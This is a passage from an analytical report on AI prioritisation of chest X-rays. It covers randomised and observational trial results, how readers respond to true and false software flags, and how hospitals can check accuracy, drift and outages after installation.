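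Even so, faster reporting cannot explain a fall from almost 15 hours to less than an hour and a half. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132. At 2 minutes per X-ray, a radiologist could report them all in about four and a half hours, and the average X-ray would be finished after a little over two. Most of the time in the first session must have been spent on something other than reading these X-rays.

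Much of the apparent gain may come from comparing a live queue with a saved one. Turnaround time was measured from the start of the radiologist's session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. With a live queue, it could include time spent waiting for new images, even time before the X-ray in question was taken. In the second session, all the images were ready at the start.

The Singapore team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of drafting, and that it did not measure how long patients waited. Sorting did work as intended within the second session, where the median was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones.

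### The LungIMPACT trial

The LungIMPACT trial avoided most of these problems by randomising when to prioritise X-rays. Woznitza and colleagues ran it from July 2023 to December 2024 at five English NHS trusts, which manage public hospitals, and included adults whose GP had requested a chest X-ray. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), lists NHS England and a cancer charity as funders. An independent statistician analysed the results.

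The trial used qXR, made by Qure.ai, and randomly assigned each weekday at each trust to prioritisation "on" or "off". On both kinds of day, qXR analysed each X-ray straight away and the person writing the report could see its marks. On "on" days only, it also flagged X-rays with suspected abnormalities in the reading queue so that staff could report them first. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of prioritisation, not whether having AI is better than having none.

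Randomising days instead of patients made the trial practical, because staff could not easily run two queues at once. It also meant patients did not have to give individual consent, and asking for consent might have changed how carefully staff handled their X-rays. Staffing varies from day to day, but the differences should largely even out over so many days.

After exclusions, the analysis included 93,326 X-rays (45,987 from "on" days and 47,339 from "off" days) from 86,945 patients. The table gives median times, but the ratio compares geometric means, which are less affected by very long waits than ordinary means are. A ratio below 1 means that times were shorter with prioritisation.

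| Time from X-ray to | Off | On | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

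X-ray reports came sooner, but CT scans and lung cancer diagnoses did not. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either. The evidence is stronger for time to CT than for time to diagnosis, because 13,347 patients had a CT scan but only 558 had lung cancer. The results are compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase in time to diagnosis, or about a week either way. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days.

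The figure for all scans is long because many patients had a CT weeks later for unrelated reasons. Those later scans could hide a real effect, so the team repeated the analysis using only scans done within 14 days, and again using only X-rays that staff had coded as needing a CT. It found no difference in either analysis.

However, a larger share of patients had a CT within 14 days on "on" days (1,452 of 42,833, or 3.4%) than on "off" days (1,314 of 44,112, or 3.0%), which is at most a hint of a small effect. An analysis of waiting times among patients who had a scan would not detect an increase in the number scanned. A simple test suggests that chance alone would seldom produce such a gap, but the comparison was not planned, and the test ignores that the trial randomised days rather than individual patients. The number scanned within three days was almost the same (241 on "on" days and 236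 on "off" days), and the extra scans did not lead to more cancer diagnoses.

### Why faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis

Prioritisation cut the median reporting time by 13 hours. The CT scans that were probably prompted by the X-ray took place after a median of 8 days, and diagnosis took about six weeks. Even if every later step had happened 13 hours earlier, the time to diagnosis would have fallen by only about 1%.

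In many cases, the later steps probably happened no sooner. Having the X-ray report half a day earlier does not change the order of the CT queue or the number of appointments. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. Having a CT on the same day as the X-ray is the recommended best practice, but only 172 patients in the whole trial did, split almost evenly between the two groups.

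An earlier trial by some of the same researchers tested a larger change. Radiographers reported X-rays before patients left the department and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, although the trial included only 49 cancers. By contrast, UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* stresses that LungIMPACT left the usual care pathway as it was.

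The large number of flags also made prioritisation harder. qXR marked an opacity, a hazy or dense area in the lung, on 19,215 of the X-rays where it and the report disagreed about some finding. These alone were a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial, without counting those where qXR and the report agreed. With so many suspected abnormalities, "immediate" reporting was unrealistic for departments that already had a backlog, and the median reporting time on "on" days was still 34 hours.

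For some patients, the content of the report mattered more than its timing. For 450 of the 558 cancers, qXR classified the X-ray as abnormal and it was also reported as abnormal, and the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. In another 53 patients, qXR classified the X-ray as abnormal but it was reported as normal, and the median was 106 days. Reading these X-rays sooner would only have produced a normal report sooner. The analysis was unplanned, and some of the tumours may have been very hard to see, but it suggests that missed findings delay diagnosis more than waiting for the X-ray to be read does.

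### Pneumothorax flags in LungIMPACT

In the trial, qXR and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed most of these, including every disagreement about a potentially serious finding such as pneumothorax. Among the reviewed X-rays, 11 of qXR's pneumothorax flags were right and 447 were wrong. The software missed 3 other pneumothoraces.

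Dividing 11 by 458 gives 2.4%, but this is not the positive predictive value for all patients, because the group includes only X-rays on which qXR and the report disagreed about at least one finding. This selection removes correct pneumothorax flags when the report agreed with qXR on every finding. It keeps almost all the false flags, since a false flag normally creates a disagreement. The radiologists also did not necessarily miss the 11 correctly flagged cases. Some of the reports may have mentioned the pneumothorax but disagreed with qXR about another finding.

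The true share of correct flags depends on how many agreed cases fall outside the group. With 50 such cases, 61 of 508 flags would be right, or 12%. With 100, the share would be 20%. Half the flags would be right only if there were 436 such cases, which seems a lot for patients well enough to visit a GP.

The number of false alarms is easier to estimate, at about 447 among 93,326 X-rays. That is roughly one in 200, which implies a specificity of about 99.5%. Across all five trusts, it amounts to little more than one false pneumothorax flag per working day. At the 92% specificity that Hillis and colleagues measured, Annalise's software would have raised more than 7,000 false flags. Most of the difference is probably due to the patients, since GP patients can usually stand for their X-ray and rarely have chest drains.

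In the trial, 4,994 of the 26,505 reviewed X-rays (18.8%) had an actionable finding, based on the totals for each category of action. The abstract gives a higher figure of 6,750, or 23.9% of the disagreements, because it wrongly includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed after the team capped the number of reviews for less serious findings.

### From suspected cancer to emergency pneumothorax

LungIMPACT is the best evidence that faster reports do not necessarily lead to faster care, but its result does not transfer directly to pneumothorax. A patient with possible cancer needs a CT, a clinic appointment and often a biopsy before treatment can begin, while a patient with a large pneumothorax may need only a phone call and a doctor who can put in a drain. Saving 13 hours makes little difference to a process that takes six weeks, but it could matter a great deal for a pneumothorax that can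 be treated within the hour.

Reordering could help GP patients more than hospital patients, whose doctors have often already looked at the X-ray, although pneumothorax is rarer among GP patients. However, radiographers at the five trusts could alert colleagues to a worrying X-ray on both "on" and "off" days, and they probably would have done so for an obvious pneumothorax.

The trial ran only in routine weekday sessions, so it provides no evidence about nights and weekends, when Cleveland's software seems to have helped most. It also didn't measure how quickly patients with a pneumothorax received a report or treatment, and it probably included too few such patients for a useful comparison.

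A randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues included emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. According to the Singapore paper, it found no significant difference in workflow efficiency when doctors had AI help interpreting chest X-rays. The trial tested AI as a reading aid, so it does not show whether reordering the reading queue would help such patients.

### The Glasgow trial

A second large trial of qXR, called RADICAL, took place in Glasgow. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* describes a trial of 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals, with a year of data collection and a year of follow-up. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which three groups of hospitals started using the software two months apart, so the researchers could compare groups that had it with those still waiting. Having only three groups makes it hard to separate the software's effect from other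 changes over the same months.

Veeva's *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung* lists the main outcome as the time from the X-ray to a decision on whether to recommend a CT. This decision comes before the scan, so the trial could show a benefit at a step that LungIMPACT did not measure. The papers published by the end of October 2026 cover the study plan, interviews and the software's accuracy, but not this outcome.

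In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 members of staff before the software arrived and 14 of them again at least five months later. Staff generally thought that patients with suspicious X-rays now had a CT within a few days. Both of the interviewed patients with lung cancer also described a fast process. Such impressions may be misleading, because staff in LungIMPACT could have noticed that reports came sooner even though the time to diagnosis did not change.

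*Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026) compared qXR with a panel of radiologists who judged whether each X-ray called for urgent investigation. Radiologists and Qure.ai had together chosen five of the software's findings, such as a nodule or a mass, to trigger a flag. In the test images, this rule flagged 11% of X-rays but found only 43% of those the panel judged urgent. A rule fitted to local data found 60% while flagging about 13%. Under the first rule, more than half of the urgent X-rays would stay in the ordinary queue, which would limit any gain in average waiting time.

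### Time to oxygen and to a chest drain

Woznitza and colleagues know of only one other randomised trial of prioritising chest X-rays, the Glasgow trial. Both trials concern lung cancer. The evidence on pneumothorax treatment comes from non-randomised comparisons.

The largest study, *Impact of Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Detection and Electronic Notification System for Pneumothorax* (Oh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), took place at an 818-bed general hospital. In May 2022 the hospital introduced software that checked every chest X-ray for pneumothorax. For 33 senior doctors and their trainees, it also alerted the referring doctor and the radiologist at the same time. Another 155 doctors had the detection software but not the alerts. The analysis covered 603,028 X-rays taken between January 2018 and April 2023, 2% of which showed a pneumothorax.

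Oh and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much each group changed. If the time to a drain fell by 20 minutes for doctors with alerts and by 34 minutes for doctors without them, the estimated effect would be a 14-minute delay. The method accounts for permanent differences between the groups and for changes that affect both equally. It fails if something other than the alerts changes in only one group.

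| Treatment | Estimated effect of alerts (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | −143.8 | −277.8 to −9.9 |
| Removing air by needle or chest drain | +14.4 | −35.0 to +63.9 |
| Consulting the chest surgeons | +86.3 | −175.1 to +347.6 |

Patients whose doctors received alerts got oxygen more than two hours sooner, but there was no sign that staff removed the air with a needle or drain sooner. The interval around the estimate makes it unlikely that they did so more than about 35 minutes sooner on average. One possible reason for the difference is that staff can start oxygen at once, but for a drain they must first decide that the patient needs one and find someone able to insert it. Doctors may also have recognised most of the patients who needed a drain even without an alert.

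The oxygen result is not very secure. With three outcomes, one is fairly likely to look significant by chance, and this one only just did (p = 0.035). The period before the alerts includes the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed oxygen use more in some departments than in others. Because both groups had the detection software, the study also cannot show whether detection without alerts led to faster treatment. Still, it tests benefit more directly than any measure of reporting time, and its alerts bypass the reading queue.

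A smaller study at Seoul National University Hospital looked at follow-up X-rays of patients who were at known risk of a pneumothorax because they had just had a needle biopsy of the lung. Such biopsies cause a pneumothorax in 16% to 38% of cases, and most resolve without a drain, according to Radiology Business' *AI-assisted pneumothorax detection via chest radiographs reduces invasive procedures for patients*. Readers with AI found 74.5% of the smallest pneumothoraces, compared with 51.4% without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI detects pneumothorax after lung needle biopsies*.

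Among patients with a pneumothorax, 2% later needed a drainage catheter when readers had AI, compared with 5% when they did not. Earlier recognition may have allowed doctors to manage some cases without a catheter. But finding more small pneumothoraces would also lower the percentage, even if the number of catheters stayed the same, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The average time from the X-ray to the catheter was 25.2 hours with AI and 26.5 hours without. Doctors often watch a pneumothorax after a biopsy to see whether it grows, so most of that time was probably spent on observation rather than waiting for a report.

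## How clinicians respond to flags and how hospitals monitor the software

A flag can change how a doctor interprets an X-ray as well as when the doctor opens it. Reader experiments measure this by showing doctors X-rays with and without the software's output. Researchers can also deliberately show wrong output in these experiments, which would be unethical with patients waiting for a report. After installation, the hospital itself has to check whether the software still works on its patients.

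### Which readers improve

The English study by Novak and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation*, tested how well the kinds of clinicians who often see an X-ray first detect pneumothorax. Eighteen clinicians from six specialties and several grades read 395 X-rays, 189 of which showed a pneumothorax, first without help and then, after a break, with the output of Critical Care Suite, the GE product used in Cleveland. Average sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 78.1%, and among junior clinicians from 56.0% to 77.7%. Specificity hardly changed (93.9% without help and 95.8% with it). Because everyone did the unaided reading first, practice may explain a little of the gain. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, which compared six groups that included radiographers, also found that junior readers gained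 most.

Radiologists gained much less in a larger experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, with or without the probabilities from a CheXpert classifier. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's clinical history did help. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, so they may not apply to pneumothorax.

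The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a reader combines two sources of information:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the software's score) + d × log(reader's own odds)

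The likelihood ratio is how often the software gives such a score when the finding is present, divided by how often it does so when the finding is absent. A reader who combines the information correctly has b = d = 1 and uses the ratio calculated among X-rays that look the same to that reader. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the score is four times as common with the finding as without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives even odds, a risk of 50%. But the software may be responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. Among X-rays with that shadow, the score might be only 1.5 times as common with the finding as without it, and the correct risk would be 27%.

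In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the software too little weight and treated its score as independent of what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training corrects these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone.

It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 participants from the same experiment. None of years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI or accuracy without help predicted who gained. The study measured skill and gain on different patients. Measuring both on the same patients would have made weak readers appear to gain most, because anyone who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will tend to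 do better on them next time, with or without software.

This does not contradict the English result. The English readers were frontline clinicians rather than radiologists, and their grades were fixed before the test, so luck could not have created the difference between grades. A hospital might therefore benefit more from showing the output to junior emergency doctors than to its radiologists. A 2026 trial by Lemke and colleagues, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, also found no gain in accuracy for radiologists, although they read faster.

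### Trusting a false flag

In Yu and colleagues' analysis, the software's accuracy predicted its effect on radiologists. Their average error fell by 0.7 points when the software's probability was within 20 percentage points of the reference, and rose by about 17 points when the probability was off by more than 80. Pneumothorax was among the findings for which better predictions gave better results.

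In two small experiments, researchers made up the wrong output themselves. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half with lung cancer, and labelled each "normal" or "abnormal", deliberately getting 12 wrong. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, drew boxes on X-rays with and without lung nodules or masses and told three radiologists that the boxes came from AI. The table gives the share of readings that were wrong.

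| Experiment | Output shown | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy lung labelled "abnormal" | 51% | 81–86% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer labelled "normal" | 3% | 21–33% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Box on an X-ray without a lesion | 14% | 36% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | No box on an X-ray with a lesion | 44% | 53% |

The effects are in the same direction, but their sizes are uncertain. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, so the 21–33% range comes from 20 readings in each of three versions of the test. In the other experiment, five of the eight additional errors on false boxes came from one radiologist, who agreed with the boxes on about 95% of images.

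The RSNA press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. When a box marked the suspicious area, accuracy was 92.8% if the advice was right and 23.6% if it was wrong. The press release doesn't give accuracy without advice, so part of that gap may be because the X-rays with wrong advice were harder. Physicians also decided faster when the advice came with a box than when it came with similar images from earlier patients, whether or not the advice was right.

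Both experienced and inexperienced readers can rely too heavily on advice, whether they think it comes from software or from a person. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), gave readers advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI-generated.

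*Navigating the Spectrum* points out that the worst consequence of believing a false pneumothorax flag is an unnecessary chest drain. A false flag that only moves an X-ray up the reading queue wastes some of the reader's time, but it becomes more dangerous if a tired doctor treats it as a diagnosis.

### Ignoring a true flag

Doctors also reject correct output. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and calls its opposite automation bias. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, two of the three radiologists gave a wrong answer on about 15% of the lesions that a box had correctly marked. In 53 LungIMPACT patients, the reader missed cancer on an X-ray that the software had classed as abnormal, and these cases may be further examples of algorithmic aversion.

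The evidence on pneumothorax comes from a Turkish simulation, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, in which 231 emergency physicians each judged 20 X-rays before and after seeing the software's marks, which were always correct. Physicians initially missed a subtle pneumothorax 339 times. After seeing the mark, they ordered a CT scan 211 of those times but not the other 128 (38%).

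That 38% probably overstates how often physicians ignored the software, because a physician convinced by the mark might see no need for a CT. The questions asked before and after the mark were also worded differently. The share of CT orders rose by 5.7 percentage points even on X-rays without a pneumothorax, where the software marked nothing, so some of the apparent response came from the wording.

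A more specific worry is alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to flags because so many are false. In the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 1% prevalence, about 15% of flags are right, and the chance that ten in a row are false is about 19%. None of the experiments described here measured whether readers miss more true flags after a long run of false ones. Sessions with a few dozen X-rays, many of them true cases, are poorly suited to testing this.

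### Reading unflagged X-rays less carefully

A radiologist may search an X-ray less carefully when the software has not flagged it. The higher miss rates in the table fit this concern, but a "normal" label is stronger reassurance than the absence of a flag. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, 12 X-rays had a lesion with no box around it. On these, one radiologist gave 2 correct answers in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes. The eye tracking does not show that the first radiologist searched less. An appendix seems to have the columns for the two sessions reversed. If the columns are swapped back, this radiologist looked at more of the lung on these X-rays when boxes were in use, despite giving fewer correct answers.

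The data from routine work cover only reading speed. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays read by 11 radiologists, with AI used for about half of the X-rays. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI saved 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and only where the software found nothing. The patients in the AI period were about a year younger on average, which may have made their X-rays slightly easier to read. Nobody counted missed findings, so it is unclear whether the faster reading was harmless.

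Sorting the queue could also affect how radiologists read by changing what they expect to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that triage concentrates cancers in one part of the reading list, which may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. In the example above, one in 6.5 flagged X-rays shows a pneumothorax, compared with about one in 940 unflagged ones.

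A hospital can avoid some of these effects by changing the order of the queue without telling the reader why. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a hospital where software reordered CT scans for bleeding in the brain without the radiologists knowing. The median time to a report for non-urgent scans that the software flagged fell from 512 to 19 minutes. But readers who would benefit from a correct mark, such as junior doctors, no longer see it.

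### A silent trial and a local threshold

Before staff see any flags, a hospital can run the software on its own X-rays for several weeks to measure how many images it flags, how many it fails to process and how quickly each result arrives. The hospital should break these figures down by X-ray machine, department and patient position, because a good average can hide poor performance on one machine.

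Measuring accuracy takes far more images. One emergency department sample described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* had 346 chest X-rays but only four pneumothoraces. The software found three of them, a sensitivity of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. A hospital can add known cases from its archive, including small pneumothoraces and patients without a chest drain. It can then estimate sensitivity from the known cases and the number of false alarms from the ordinary X-rays.

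If the product allows it, the hospital can then choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missed findings against the harm of false alarms. It should check that threshold on a separate set of images, since a threshold tuned on a few dozen cases will look better on those cases than on new ones.

### Logging disagreements

Once the software is in use, the easiest way to check it regularly is to compare its flags with the finished reports. If the software flags a pneumothorax that the report does not mention, a second radiologist can decide whether the flag was a false alarm or the first radiologist missed the pneumothorax. If the report describes a pneumothorax that the software did not flag, the software probably missed it. The LungIMPACT team reviewed disagreements this way.

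*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives an idea of the review workload. It compared three products and two radiologists on 3,902 brain CT scans. The results from all three products and both radiologists were negative for 3,517 scans, which left 385, or about 10%, to review. These contained 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one product had detected. The count excludes any bleed that all five missed.

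A log of disagreements can also miss errors when radiologists see the flag before they write the report, because a radiologist who accepts a false flag will write a report that agrees with it. The thyroid ultrasound review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one, as well as how often they corrected a wrong one. Recording all three for every X-ray would slow the queue, but a hospital could do it for a random sample.

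### How many X-rays reveal a fall in sensitivity

Suppose the software's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 90% and has fallen to 80%. If the hospital knows the old value exactly, the number of true cases it needs is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the software's sensitivity has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The result is (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01, or about 86 cases. In practice, the old sensitivity is also an estimate, so comparing two periods takes about 199 cases in each.

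| Comparison | Pneumothoraces needed | X-rays at 1% prevalence | X-rays at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a known 90% | 86 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
| Between two periods | 199 in each | 19,900 in each | 199,000 in each |

A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need 43 days for the simplest comparison at 1% prevalence and well over a year at 0.1%. These figures assume that someone finds every pneumothorax, including those that both the software and the radiologist missed.

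If a hospital doesn't search for pneumothoraces that both the software and the radiologists missed, a fall in the software's sensitivity looks smaller than it is. Suppose the software used to flag 90 of every 100 pneumothoraces and now flags 80. A review confirms all the flagged cases, and radiologists report only half of the rest. The hospital used to know of 95 cases and would have calculated a sensitivity of 90/95, or 95%. It now knows of 90 cases and calculates 80/90, or 89%, so a drop of 10 percentage points appears as a drop of 6.

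Re-reading a random sample of unflagged X-rays is a slow way to find missed pneumothoraces. In 1,000 such images, a radiologist would expect to find one if the software's sensitivity is 90% and two if it is 80%. Hospitals can find them more efficiently by checking images that scored just below the threshold and patients who soon afterwards had a chest drain, or a chest CT or another X-ray that showed a pneumothorax. This search over-represents patients whose pneumothorax caused problems or led to more tests. In principle, hospitals can correct for this by adding a random sample of the remaining images and giving each case found there more weight to account for the images not sampled.

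The number of flags is easy to track but barely changes when sensitivity falls. At 1% prevalence, the same department would expect about 82 flags a week, and chance alone could move this by about 18 in either direction. A fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would raise the number to about 151, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower it by only one or two.

### New scanners and software versions

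Performance can drift over time because the patients, the images or the software change. For example, a new scanner or a change in image processing could shift the scores. Moving between hospitals can have a large effect, as when Chapagai and colleagues' network almost stopped flagging edema on images from Stanford.

The hospital can test a new software version by running a fixed set of its own stored X-rays through both the old and new versions. This needs fewer cases than comparing two periods because each image serves as its own control. Suppose the old version flags 90 of 100 stored pneumothoraces. The new version misses 12 of these but flags 2 that the old version missed, for a total of 80. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The set should also include X-rays without a pneumothorax, since a new version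 may find more cases just by flagging more X-rays overall.

A hospital cannot use stored images to test how the software handles a new scanner, because those images came from older scanners. For the first few weeks, it can compare the new scanner's scores and flag rate with those of other scanners used for similar patients, and have a radiologist check more of the new scanner's images. A sudden drop in all the scores would more likely indicate a technical fault, such as inverted brightness, than a change in the patients.

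### Images without a result

Some X-rays never get a valid score, for example because the file is damaged, the image cuts off part of the lung or a side view is mislabelled as frontal. Automated checks can catch some of these problems before the classifier runs. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, developed a set of such tools and tested them on data from 39 centres in seven countries. A check that rejects too many images may stop the classifier from assessing very sick patients, whose portable X-rays are often the worst positioned.

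The reading queue therefore needs a separate "not analysed" status. Without it, these X-rays wait with the ones that the software has judged negative. Moving a few unanalysed X-rays to the front delays the others only slightly. In the earlier example of a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, giving priority to an extra 2% of images would lengthen the average wait for unflagged ones from 28.5 to about 29 minutes.

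Clinicians may still misunderstand the message they see when an AI withholds a prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using chest X-rays and other clinical information. In some cases, the AI withheld one or more predictions, most of which the researchers knew to be wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians then failed to choose 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the condition was absent.

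The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and its task was broader than reading an X-ray. Still, the study suggests that "not analysed, read as usual" would be a safer message than a blank space, and that staff need training in what it means.

### When the software is down

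If the software stops, the queue should return to its previous order, with urgent requests first. In the busy department, the average wait for a pneumothorax would rise from 5.4 minutes to 27. The increase would be larger at a hospital like the one in Cleveland, where nobody read routine X-rays overnight unless the software flagged them.

A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous, because staff may take the absence of flags as good news. With 200 X-rays a day spread evenly over 24 hours, the department would expect about four flags in eight hours, and the chance of none is about 2%. Eight hours without a flag would be a good reason to check the system. Software that normally raises one flag a day could be down for much longer before anyone became suspicious. The department could detect a complete failure sooner by sending a known test image through the system every hour and alerting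 staff if the expected flag does not come back.

After a restart, the software should process unread X-rays before those that already have a report. Otherwise, the flags that could still change the reading order arrive last, and readers get a burst of alerts about patients whose reports they have already finished.
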